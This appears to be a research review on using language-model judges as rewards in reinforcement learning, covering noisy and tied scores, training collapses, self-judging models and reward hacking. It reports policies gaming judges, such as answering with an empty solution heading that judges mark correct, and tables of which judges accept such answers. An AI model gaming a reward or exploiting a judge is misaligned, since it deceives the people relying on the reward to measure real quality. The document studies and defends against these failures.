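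In their experiments, a run that used averaged rewards and divided by the group's standard deviation diverged. After about 850 updates, the KL divergence of the policy, Llama-3.2-3B, from its reference copy had risen from 0.6 to 47. This run had no control on the length of the lists. When the researchers added one and trained Qwen3.5-2B instead, averaged rewards worked as well as rewards of 0 or 1, and dividing by the group's standard deviation improved the results by 0.58 points. Because both the model and the length control changed, the comparison can't show which prevented the divergence. Li and colleagues describe the amplification as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

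When a judge is biased, longer training makes the problem worse. If the judge usually scores long answers half a point too high, repeated updates make long answers more likely, which can lead to reward hacking.

### Tied scores

A judge that gives every response in a group the same score teaches the policy nothing about that prompt. Every advantage is zero, and the computation that produced the eight responses goes to waste. Partial ties are less obvious. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Of the 28 possible pairs of responses, 15 are tied. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation 0.28, which gives these advantages:

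| Reward | Number of responses | Advantage | Advantage if the 0 were a 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | +0.44 | +0.54 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.27 | −1.62 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.40 | −1.62 |

The response with a reward of 0 accounts for 82% of the group's squared advantages. If the judge had given that response a 0.6 instead, the other response with a 0.6 would have received a penalty six times as large, despite being unchanged. A single mistaken zero can therefore distort the update for the whole group. The six top responses remain tied in either case, so training can't distinguish between them.

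Ties like these were common in Zhang and colleagues' training runs. Their judges checked each response against a list of written criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. The table shows the range during the first 80 updates across eight settings, which combined two small policies, two judges and two subjects.

| What the judge wrote | Pairs with equal rewards | Groups with all rewards equal |
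|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 26.3–38.0% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Verdict, then critique | 27.8–45.5% | 3.6–14.2% |
| Verdict only | 30.0–69.4% | 4.4–38.8% |
| Critique, then verdict, for all criteria in one call | 31.8–63.6% | 5.2–33.8% |

Ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion, in place of true or false, reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings.

A judge can also give almost every answer the same score. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes policies that answer medical questions from retrieved documents, with a reward that depends on whether a checker finds the answer supported by the evidence. A checker that calls nearly every claim neutral, meaning neither supported nor contradicted, would make the rewards almost identical. The researchers changed only the checker and kept the policy, document search and reward weights fixed. With a checker called Likelihood-NLI,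 the training signal collapsed, and a Llama policy ended with a support rate of 0%. They conclude that whether a policy can learn from a checker depends on the distribution of the checker's outputs and not on its accuracy. The experiment supports the claim about distribution better than the claim about accuracy, because a new checker can change both.

### Critiques before or after the verdict

A judge that produces more ties can still train a better policy. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, judges that gave the verdict before the critique usually trained the best policies, but they produced more ties than critique-first judges in six of the eight settings. With the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, verdict-first judging produced more ties in all four settings, and its benefit for training was clearest there. A policy of 1.5 billion parameters trained with this judge scored 0.346 on held-out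 science questions with verdict-first judging and 0.302 with critique-first judging. With the larger judge, gpt-oss-20b, it scored 0.334 with either order.

One possible explanation is that some of the contrast from critique-first judging was noise. Random errors break ties just as real differences do, so a low tie rate doesn't prove that the judge can tell good responses from bad.

The advantage of putting the verdict first may not extend to larger policies. When the policy and judge had 7 billion parameters each, putting the verdict first raised scores on three of four tests by 0.001 to 0.009. The score on the fourth fell from 0.533 to 0.498, a larger loss than the three gains combined.

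### Accuracy and training value

Zhang and colleagues also measured each judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those of three stronger models. In all four of its settings, gpt-oss-20b was less accurate when it rated responses from 0 to 10 than when it gave true-or-false verdicts, but the policies trained on its ratings were better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores separated more responses, which seems to have outweighed the loss of accuracy. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, however, because ratings earned partial credit for near misses.

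In other comparisons, higher accuracy went with better training results. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter judge with the 20-billion-parameter one, in the standard critique-first format, improved the policy in seven of eight comparisons, though never by more than 0.032. A judge's accuracy is therefore useful to know, but it is not enough to determine which of two judges will train the better policy.

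A more capable judge does not necessarily train a better policy. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge performed about as well as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading commercial model. The 235-billion-parameter judge left slightly fewer groups in which every response passed or every response failed. The commercial judge, a Claude Sonnet model, favoured longer responses, so more of the trained policy's answers reached the length limit.

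A more stable score does not always train a better policy. In the travel-planning experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the judge's overall score varied about twice as much between rewrites of a plan for eight people as a score built from five fixed criteria. Yet the policy trained on the overall score produced more useful plans, scoring 6.50 for usefulness against 6.31 for the policy trained on the fixed criteria. Zheng and colleagues' own reward, which fixes each traveller's weight in advance, reached 7.07. It also replaces much of the judge's work with automatic checks, so the gain can't be attributed to lower variance alone.

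### Screening a judge before training

Accuracy tests, tie rates and repeated scoring are each incomplete. A tie rate shows how often responses get different scores but not whether those differences are real, and repeated scoring measures noise but not whether the differences between responses are larger than the noise. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) combine the two measurements in a test that they run before training, described in *Thomson*, a report on a family of models from Thomson Reuters.

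1. They take a fixed set of prompts, with several responses to each.
2. The judge scores every response several times under identical settings.
3. The variance among repeated scores of the same response, averaged over all responses, gives the judge noise, $\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2$.
4. They draw one score at random for each response, as training would, and calculate the average variance within a group, $\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2$.
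5. The second variance contains both noise and lasting differences between responses, so subtracting the noise leaves the differences. Their ratio to the noise is

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2} - 1$$

With a judge noise of 0.6 points in both groups at the start of this section, the test would distinguish them, which the advantages could not. In the group whose responses differed in quality, the scores had a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 0.36, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 3.2. In the group whose responses were equally good, both variances are 0.36, so the SNR is zero. A real test would pool many prompts, since estimates from a single group are unreliable.

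Chen and colleagues use the test to reject judges whose scores differ mainly because of noise, and to choose the judge model, its instructions, how long it reasons and how many criteria it assesses per call. They found that the ratio imperfectly predicted whether a reward would rise during training. They don't try to maximise the ratio, because a judge that reliably gave the longest response the highest score would have an excellent one. They use the judgments of experts in law, tax and other fields to check separately whether the lasting differences in scores correspond to quality.

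### Rankings in place of scores

Another approach is to stop asking the judge for a score. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first trained two models on the same human preferences, a scalar reward model and a judge that compares two responses. The judge was much better at picking the preferred response, but with 3 billion parameters it produced a policy that was hardly any better than the reward model's, scoring 31.4% against 30.5% on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended chat.

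Noisy or tied scores can come from the way comparisons are converted to scores. The usual method compares each response with one reference response and rewards it with the probability that the judge assigns to preferring it over the reference. After the judge has reasoned to a conclusion, that probability is a poor measure of how much better the response is. It often collapses, and any remaining variation may reflect the judge's confidence more than the response's quality.

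RRC counts wins instead. In one version, each response competes with the others in its group, and its reward is the number it beats. In the other, each response competes with anchors, a fixed set of responses written by a reference model. The judge can also repeat each comparison and decide it by majority vote. The table shows results with reward models and a policy of 8 billion parameters. The policy reasons before answering.

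| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% |
| Judge's probability | 35.8% | 7.8% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 11.2% |

Win counts prevent a single outlier from dominating the update. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently, each wins a different number of comparisons, from zero to seven, and the advantages rise in equal steps from −1.43 to +1.43. A narrow win and an overwhelming one earn the same reward, so win counts in a consistent ranking reflect only each response's place, although Wang and colleagues argue that they also reflect how much better one response is than another.

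Ranking responses within the group also doesn't solve the original problem. Eight equally good responses must still be put in some order, so noise decides which of them the policy learns to prefer. Anchors handle this better, because equally good responses can beat the same anchors and tie. But anchors can require more comparisons, since comparing eight responses with one another takes at most 28, while comparing each of them with eight anchors takes 64.

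### The same criteria for every response

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, kept the single score and tried to make it steadier. A judge that works out its criteria while reading a response may apply different standards to responses in the same group. Their 4-billion-parameter judge instead writes its criteria from the prompt alone, then scores every response against that list from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. They trained it to improve both its criteria and its assessments.

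The table shows how much its scores varied over four readings, averaged across three benchmarks, and how often it preferred the right response.

| | Variance with the same criteria | Variance with new criteria each time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.621 | 1.423 | 72.8% |
| Trained judge | 0.181 | 0.441 | 81.1% |

For both models, writing new criteria for each reading more than doubled the variance. Most of the noise in such a judge's scores can therefore come from changes in its criteria.

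Hu and colleagues then used the judge to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 updates. With groups of eight, the policy's score on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2 rose from 9.8 to 18.2. It reached 13.5 with a similar judge that wrote its criteria separately for each response, and 13.6 with CompassJudger, an older judge with 32 billion parameters. The trained judge was both steadier and more accurate than CompassJudger, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of noise.

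Half-point steps still produce ties, and averaging several scores for each response breaks many of them. With groups of four, averaging four scores per response raised the result from 16.3 to 17.6. Doubling the group to eight and scoring each response once gave 18.2, though the two results are within each other's margins of error. The first method needs four responses and 16 judgments per prompt, while the second needs eight of each. When judging a response takes more computation than writing one, a larger group may be the more efficient way to cope with a noisy judge.

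## Runs that collapse or oscillate

Noisy or tied scores usually lower a policy's performance by a few points. Sometimes a run breaks down altogether, and the policy stops answering questions or its quality swings widely from one checkpoint to the next. A faulty judge can cause these failures, but similar ones also occur in runs that use no judge.

### Reading a training log

During training, developers usually record the average reward, the average response length, the KL divergence from the starting model, and a separate measure of quality, such as a score from a reference judge or a benchmark.

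In a collapse, the separate measure falls far below its earlier level and stays there. Length or KL divergence often changes abruptly at about the same time. For maths problems, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a run as collapsed if its average reasoning length drops below a threshold, such as 500 tokens, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 updates. The 200-update requirement excludes brief dips.

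An oscillation needs repeated swings, so one peak followed by a decline isn't enough. Widely spaced checkpoints can miss the swings entirely.

The reward can stay high while a policy collapses, so it has to be compared with the separate measure:

| Reward | Separate measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Falls | The judge is rewarding bad responses |
| Falls | Falls | The responses are worse, and the judge's scores reflect it |
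| Falls | Stays level | The judge has become stricter, or the policy has moved towards responses it underrates |

The judge may still have contributed to the second pattern. Its noisy scores may have pushed the policy towards bad responses, to which the judge then correctly gave low scores.

### Empty answers that earn the full reward

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a collapse of the first type. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four responses to each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the question, a reference answer and the response, and gave a reward of 1 if it decided that the response reached the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They used REINFORCE, an older algorithm related to GRPO, with a KL penalty of 0.01.

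During the run, the average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. When given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with only the same short heading, of the kind that introduces a solution. Nearly all the other responses were a single sentence announcing a solution. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

The heading earned the reward for almost any question, so writing it was easier than solving the problem, which earned the reward only if the answer was right. Once the policy wrote little besides the heading, it no longer produced the real solutions whose rewards could have trained it to solve problems again. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this collapse.

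### How many judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten responses that contain no answer. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and the rest were short phrases, in four languages, that introduce a solution. The judges graded them as responses to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks, and every "correct" verdict was a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
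|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The highest rate matters more for training than the average, because a policy needs to find only one response that works. The rates also depended on the subject, so a judge that passes this test in one subject can fail it in another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers to general questions but 28.2% of those to competition maths problems. OpenAI's o1 accepted 17.6% on grade-school maths problems and 0.4% on competition problems.

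Blocking the ten known responses would not solve the problem. A search of 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to three of them found new phrases, and GPT-4o accepted these too. It judged one of them correct on half of the grade-school problems.

The newest judge in the study was a May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet, so the rates don't cover models from late 2026.

### Larger judges and repeated votes

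Larger Qwen2.5 judges were not always safer. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with GPT-4o's little better than chance. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters accepted far more empty answers, those with 7 and 14 billion accepted few, and those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more again.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer-checkers, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.1%. Yet the larger model accepted more than five times as many empty answers.

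Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this occasionally. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, which left the judge nothing to solve. The false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder maths. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. Removing the question is also limited to subjects like mathematics, where a judge can compare two answers without knowing the question.

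The researchers also asked four judges to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The table compares the false-positive rates with those from a single direct verdict.

| Judge | Questions | One direct verdict | Majority of five reasoned verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multi-subject | 51.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Grade-school maths | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grade-school maths | 12.8% | 87.6% |
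| Llama 3 70B | Grade-school maths | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harder maths | 85.6% | 42.5% |

Reasoning and voting changed together, so the results don't separate their effects. But voting can make an error more common if the judge makes it more than half the time. If each verdict has a 60% chance of accepting an empty answer, the majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 68% of the time.

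### Training a judge to reject empty answers

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues added examples of empty answers to its training data. They started from 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had graded. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. These sentences typically restate the task without solving it. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

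The researchers call the resulting judges Master Reward Models, or Master-RMs. The smaller one can be compared with two other judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| 160,000 graded answers and 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

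Most of the fall in the average came with training on the ordinary graded answers, although the original model also had a different prompt. Adding the first sentences to the training data mainly reduced the highest rate. It didn't make the judge too strict with real answers. The judge's agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without the first sentences.

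Zhao and colleagues tested the Master-RMs on fixed answers and did not use them to train a policy. A policy trained with them might still find another kind of response that these judges wrongly accept. For example, the researchers suggest that the judges might accept a wrong solution because phrases near its end imply that the writer has checked the work.

### A reward that rises and then falls

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, trained a 12-billion-parameter image model for virtual try-on, which produces a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment. The model made 12 pictures for each request. GPT-5-mini judged the pictures, and GRPO updated the model using the four best and the four worst.

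In one version, the judge writes a checklist for each request and marks every criterion as passed or failed. The reward is a weighted share of the criteria passed, with deductions for serious faults. It peaked near update 40, was still 0.044 above its starting level at update 60, and ended 0.160 below it. The share of criteria that the judge marked as failed moved the opposite way:

| Stage of training | Criteria failed |
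|---|---|
| Updates 1–5 | 11% |
| Updates 6–19 | 14% |
| Around update 40 | 3% |
| Update 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge's standards moved during training, so that pictures of similar quality received different verdicts at different times. The fail rates alone don't establish this, because the pictures changed too. A separate judge, GPT-5, counted errors in test pictures made from flat photographs of the garments. The weighted average error count fell from 6.02 before training to 5.06 at update 40, then rose to 5.60 at update 60. At least part of the increase in failed criteria is therefore probably due to worse pictures. Having the judge grade the pictures from update 40 again at the end of the run would show whether its standards had changed.

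A checklist can also become less useful as the policy improves. One checklist in the study had 37 criteria, and all eight pictures in the group passed the 19 that checked for general faults such as blur or duplicated limbs. If only 3% of the 37 criteria fail, each picture fails about one, so a single verdict can determine which picture the policy learns from. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns that small difference into a full-size update. This could explain why the run deteriorated after its peak even if the judge's standards never changed.

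The reward rose once and then fell once, so the run didn't oscillate. The fall may be the beginning of a collapse, but the reward alone doesn't show how bad the final pictures were.

### Counting errors instead

Many different pictures can satisfy a try-on request, because a garment can hang in different ways. Ikezogwo and colleagues argue that in such tasks it is easier to list a picture's errors than to write a checklist for an ideal one. They tried two ways of turning errors into a reward.

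In explicit counting, the judge lists every error with its severity, and a formula converts the list into a reward. The lists were too inconsistent to give a reliable reward. In one group of eight pictures, the number of listed errors ranged from 0 to 17. The judge listed no errors for a picture that had lost the garment's long sleeves and gave it a perfect 1.0, while a better picture that kept the sleeves got 0.874 because the judge listed two small flaws. A policy trained this way made about as many errors as before on one half of the benchmark and more on the other.

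In implicit counting, the judge considers the errors without listing them all and gives five scores between 0 and 1. The scores cover the fit of the garment, its colour and pattern, realism, lighting, and how well the rest of the photograph survives. The reward $R_i$ is their average, which the training code then adjusts within the group:

$$z_i = \frac{R_i - \text{median}(R)}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}(R) + \varepsilon}, \qquad R_i^{\text{cal}} = 0.05 + 0.95\,\sigma(z_i)$$

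MAD is the median distance from the group's median, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards would make no difference by itself, because GRPO normalises them again. But the function $\sigma$ compresses extreme values, so a picture ten units of $z$ above the median ends up only about twice as far from the middle as one a single unit above it. As with the win counts in RRC, this stops one unusual score from dominating the update.

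The table shows GPT-5's error counts at update 60. In half of the benchmark the garment lies flat, and in the other half a person is wearing it.

| Reward | Errors, garment lying flat | Errors, garment worn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Checklist | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Explicit error counting | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

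Implicit counting performed best, but only slightly better than a single overall score. Adjusting the rewards accounted for 0.06 of the improvement on the worn garments. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge from another company, ranked the three main methods in the same order on the worn garments, with implicit counting first, the overall score second and the checklist third.

The evidence that error counting is more stable is weaker. With flat garments, the error count in the error-counting run also fell to its lowest point, 4.80, at update 40 and then rose. The run's reward was 0.018 above its starting level both at update 60 and at the end of the log, so the log seems to stop at update 60. The checklist run's largest fall came after update 60.

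### A policy that judges itself

When one network is both policy and judge, as in DeepSeek-V4, training the policy also changes the judge. Dash and colleagues tested this with Cohere's Command R7B, which answered prompts and judged its own responses against a checklist. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 updates, while the reward it gave itself rose.

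In always-yes collapse, the model increasingly approves every criterion for every response. Poor responses then earn high rewards, and the policy loses the contrast between good and poor responses that it needs to improve. Dash and colleagues give two reasons why self-judging models are prone to this.

The policy and the judge make the same mistakes. If the model wrongly counts a paragraph with dashes as a bulleted list, it will write such paragraphs and also approve them. So a judge can score well on a standard test but still be unreliable on its own policy's responses.

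They also share parameters. If $R_\theta$ is the reward from a judge with parameters $\theta$, the direction that raises the average reward fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

The first term of the gradient makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The second raises the judge's scores for responses the policy already writes, and it is zero when the judge is a separate, fixed model. Standard training code calculates only the first term, but when the policy and judge share parameters, updates from that term also change the judge, and the objective doesn't penalize changes that make it more lenient.

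Dash and colleagues also trained a policy with a separate, fixed judge, which was a copy of the starting model. After 200 updates, the policy scored 73.83 on IFEval, almost exactly its starting score. The fixed judge had the same misconceptions that the judge in the collapsing run began with, but it could not become more lenient. Poor judgment thus seems to explain why the policy didn't improve, and the shared parameters seem to explain why it got worse in the collapsing run. The comparison isn't exact, since the collapsing run lasted twice as long.

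### Keeping a self-judging policy stable

Dash and colleagues combined three measures to prevent the collapse. In one, the judge votes several times on each criterion, which reduces noise in the reward and shows how certain the verdict is.

The model also trains as a judge, using a fixed set of examples with known correct verdicts and a second set drawn from the current policy's responses and labelled by the judge's own votes. A criterion counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as unmet if at most 37.5% are. The training code discards anything in between. With three votes, a criterion therefore counts as met only if all three are yes, and as unmet if no more than one is.

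The third measure is a penalty on yes votes for responses that failed at least one criterion. The full objective is

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{gen}}(\theta) + \lambda_v J_{\text{ver}}(\theta) - \lambda_p J_{\text{part}}(\theta)$$

where $J_{\text{gen}}$ is the reward for the responses, $J_{\text{ver}}$ the reward for correct verdicts and $J_{\text{part}}$ the rate of penalised yes votes. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of the last two. The penalty is blunt: if a response meets four criteria out of five, it also discourages the correct yes votes on those four. This may be why a smaller penalty worked better.

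| Version, after 100 updates | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 73.89 |
| Examples with known verdicts, three votes, $\lambda_p = 0.5$ | 74.77 |
| Penalty reduced to $\lambda_p = 0.1$ | 75.56 |
| Examples from the current policy added | 76.27 |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02 |

The complete method gained about three points and avoided a collapse for 100 updates, but the untreated run had lasted 400. Longer runs are needed to show whether the method prevents collapse or only delays it. Several of the individual gains are below one point, which is small for a benchmark of 541 prompts. The method also needs examples with known verdicts, so the model doesn't learn entirely from its own judgment. A stronger separate judge produced much larger gains.

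### When two runs of the same experiment disagree

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) report large swings that they could not fully explain, whereas the cases above each have at least a plausible mechanism. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. Some other versions used a yes-or-no verdict from Jev or GPT-4o-mini as the reward. Others used Jev except when it was uncertain, in which case GPT-4o-mini replaced it.

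They ran each version twice with different random seeds, which determine the prompts the policy sees, their order, and other random choices. The table shows how often the policy complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Before training, it complied with 28.7% of them.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Seed | Update 100 | Update 200 | Update 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 42 | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
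| | 43 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 42 | 30.7% | 23.0% | 16.3% |
| | 43 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | 42 | 4.0% | 27.3% | 6.0% |
| | 43 | 73.0% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Jev's probability, or GPT-4o-mini's verdict when Jev is uncertain | 42 | 51.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| | 43 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 9.7% |

At update 100, training on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts alone appeared to have worked very well with seed 42 and very badly with seed 43. Bad results were not confined to one seed, since seed 42 did badly when GPT-4o-mini shared the judging with Jev. Lee, Moon and colleagues call the deepest falls collapses, but the policies recovered within the next 100 updates, so the falls were temporary swings under this report's definition. Testing only the final models would not have revealed them.

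Yes-or-no rewards are one possible cause. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all eight responses to a harmful prompt received the same reward in 87–88% of groups, so those groups gave the policy no learning signal. Most of the updates would have come from the other prompts, where answering earned more reward than refusing. The policy could drift towards answering everything until harmful answers became common enough for rewards within a group to differ again, and then swing back towards refusing.

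But Jev's yes-or-no verdicts left even more groups tied, 92%, and its runs had shallower dips. The researchers conclude that yes-or-no rewards alone don't reproduce the worst falls, but they don't identify the cause. Two seeds per version are too few to reliably distinguish a difference between judges from chance. The researchers also note that results often vary more between checkpoints of one run than between rewards at any one checkpoint.

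The steadiest Llama runs used Jev's probability on harmful prompts and added a reward for helpfulness on the others. At the three checkpoints, these policies complied with 1.7% to 11.0% of harmful requests. The same reward was less consistent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which ended at 2.7% compliance with one seed and 11.7% with the other.

The study also tested newer judges for blind spots. Two human reviewers read responses that Jev had passed with high confidence and between them labelled ten harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. But the reviewers never both labelled the same response harmful, so some may be borderline cases rather than clear errors by the judges.

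### Collapse without a judge

Lee, Lee and colleagues produced collapses with a reward that needs no judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve maths problems with less reasoning, using groups of 16 responses and this reward:

$$r = c + \alpha\,c\,f(\ell) - \beta\,(1-c)\,f(\ell), \qquad f(\ell) = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning, and $L$ is the maximum length. The number $\alpha$ sets the bonus for short correct answers, and $\beta$ sets the penalty on wrong ones. The formula omits a separate bonus for correct formatting. The researchers kept $\alpha$ at 0.3 and varied $\beta$. Before training, the policy scored 88.8% on the benchmark MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens per problem.

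| $\beta$ | Accuracy, update 600 | Accuracy, update 1,200 | Tokens, update 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first seed | 88.0% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | 80.6% | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 83.8% | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 87.6% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

The runs in the first two rows differ only in the random seed, yet one policy lost about four points and the other about 29. If a judge had supplied the reward in the second run, it would have been natural to suspect that the judge caused the drop.

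GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this, because it turns small differences in reward into full-size advantages. When all 16 answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the bonus $\alpha$ cancels out of the advantages. The policy then learns to write less even when the differences in length are trivial. Similarly, $\beta$ cancels out when all 16 answers are wrong, which would explain why a penalty of 0.01 did as much damage as one of 0.10. Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps any advantage in a group of 16 from exceeding 3.75, although Lee, Lee and colleagues describe the advantages in such groups as growing without limit.

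They conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable. The table is weak evidence for that, because if half of all runs collapse even without the penalty, three collapses in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. Runs with other rewards in the study that penalised long wrong answers also collapsed, which strengthens the case. But the mechanism is uncertain, because the formula above penalises short wrong answers more, whereas the researchers' explanation assumes that long ones are penalised more.

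The paper's own remedy, ACOER, gives a length bonus only to correct answers, measures length against a running average, and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. The paper reports that ACOER cut token use on MATH-500 by 62% while keeping accuracy close to the original model's.

In another example, the KL divergence of Li and colleagues' film-recommendation policy rose to 47. The reward came from stored Reddit replies and involved no judge, so a judge could not have caused the rise.

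### What a run must show before the judge is blamed

A falling curve in a run with a judge is not enough evidence against the judge. Four checks would make the case much stronger:

1. Give the judge the bad responses and see whether it scores them highly. Zhao and colleagues did this after their run collapsed, and the 90% approval rate is the most direct evidence in any of these cases.
2. Save a set of responses early in the run and have the judge score them again at intervals. If the scores change by more than the judge's usual noise, the judge or its criteria have changed. If they don't, the change is in the policy's responses. This is the check that the virtual try-on result needs.
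3. Replace the judge and keep everything else the same. Dash and colleagues came close to this when they compared a judge that shared the policy's parameters with a fixed copy of the starting model.
4. Repeat the run with several seeds for each judge. If half of all runs collapse regardless of the judge, five collapses in a row would still happen by chance about 3% of the time.

A judge that gives high scores to empty answers is faulty even if the policy learns to produce them in only one run in ten, and it is worth repairing whatever caused a particular collapse. But showing that one judge makes training less stable than another requires repeated runs with both, because stability depends on how often runs fail.

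## Reward hacking in runs that look healthy

A collapse is usually visible in the training log, as when the policy that Zhao and colleagues trained shrank its responses to a single heading. Reward hacking can be invisible there, because the judge may score consistently, the reward may rise smoothly, and the responses may stay fluent even though the policy isn't improving. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality that doesn't share the judge's errors.

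### Wrong answers that look right

The problem is easiest to see in mathematics, where researchers can check every answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies with GRPO on grade-school problems. The judge read each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The reward came from the probabilities the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the final answer was right. The judge's parameters were fixed and its scoring involved no random sampling, so judge noise can't explain the results.

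The table covers 150 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. For the training responses, it compares the first ten updates with the best ten.

| Source of the reward | Answers to new problems that the judge accepts | Accuracy of training responses | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 49% → 66% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 51% → 74% | 61% → 59% |
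| Judge with 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 50% → 72% | 61% → 61% |
| The correct answers | – | 52% → 75% | 61% → 65% |

Even a log of true accuracy on the training responses would have looked healthy. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, that accuracy rose by 23 points, as much as it did when the reward came from the correct answers. The policy samples its tokens at random during training, and when Wang checked several policies at update 50, they had mostly learned to give their most likely answer more often, without finding better answers. On a larger test of 500 new problems, the policy rewarded using the correct answers gained 5.4 points.

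Accuracy can stay flat for reasons other than a faulty judge. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters made no detectable gain on new problems even when the reward came from the correct answers.

The accepted errors can be small. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

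Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but size did not reliably predict acceptance across families. When Wang trained the smaller policy, the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 16% to 47% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, from 28% to 76% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, and from 27% to 89% with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge.

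### Judges that score without reasoning

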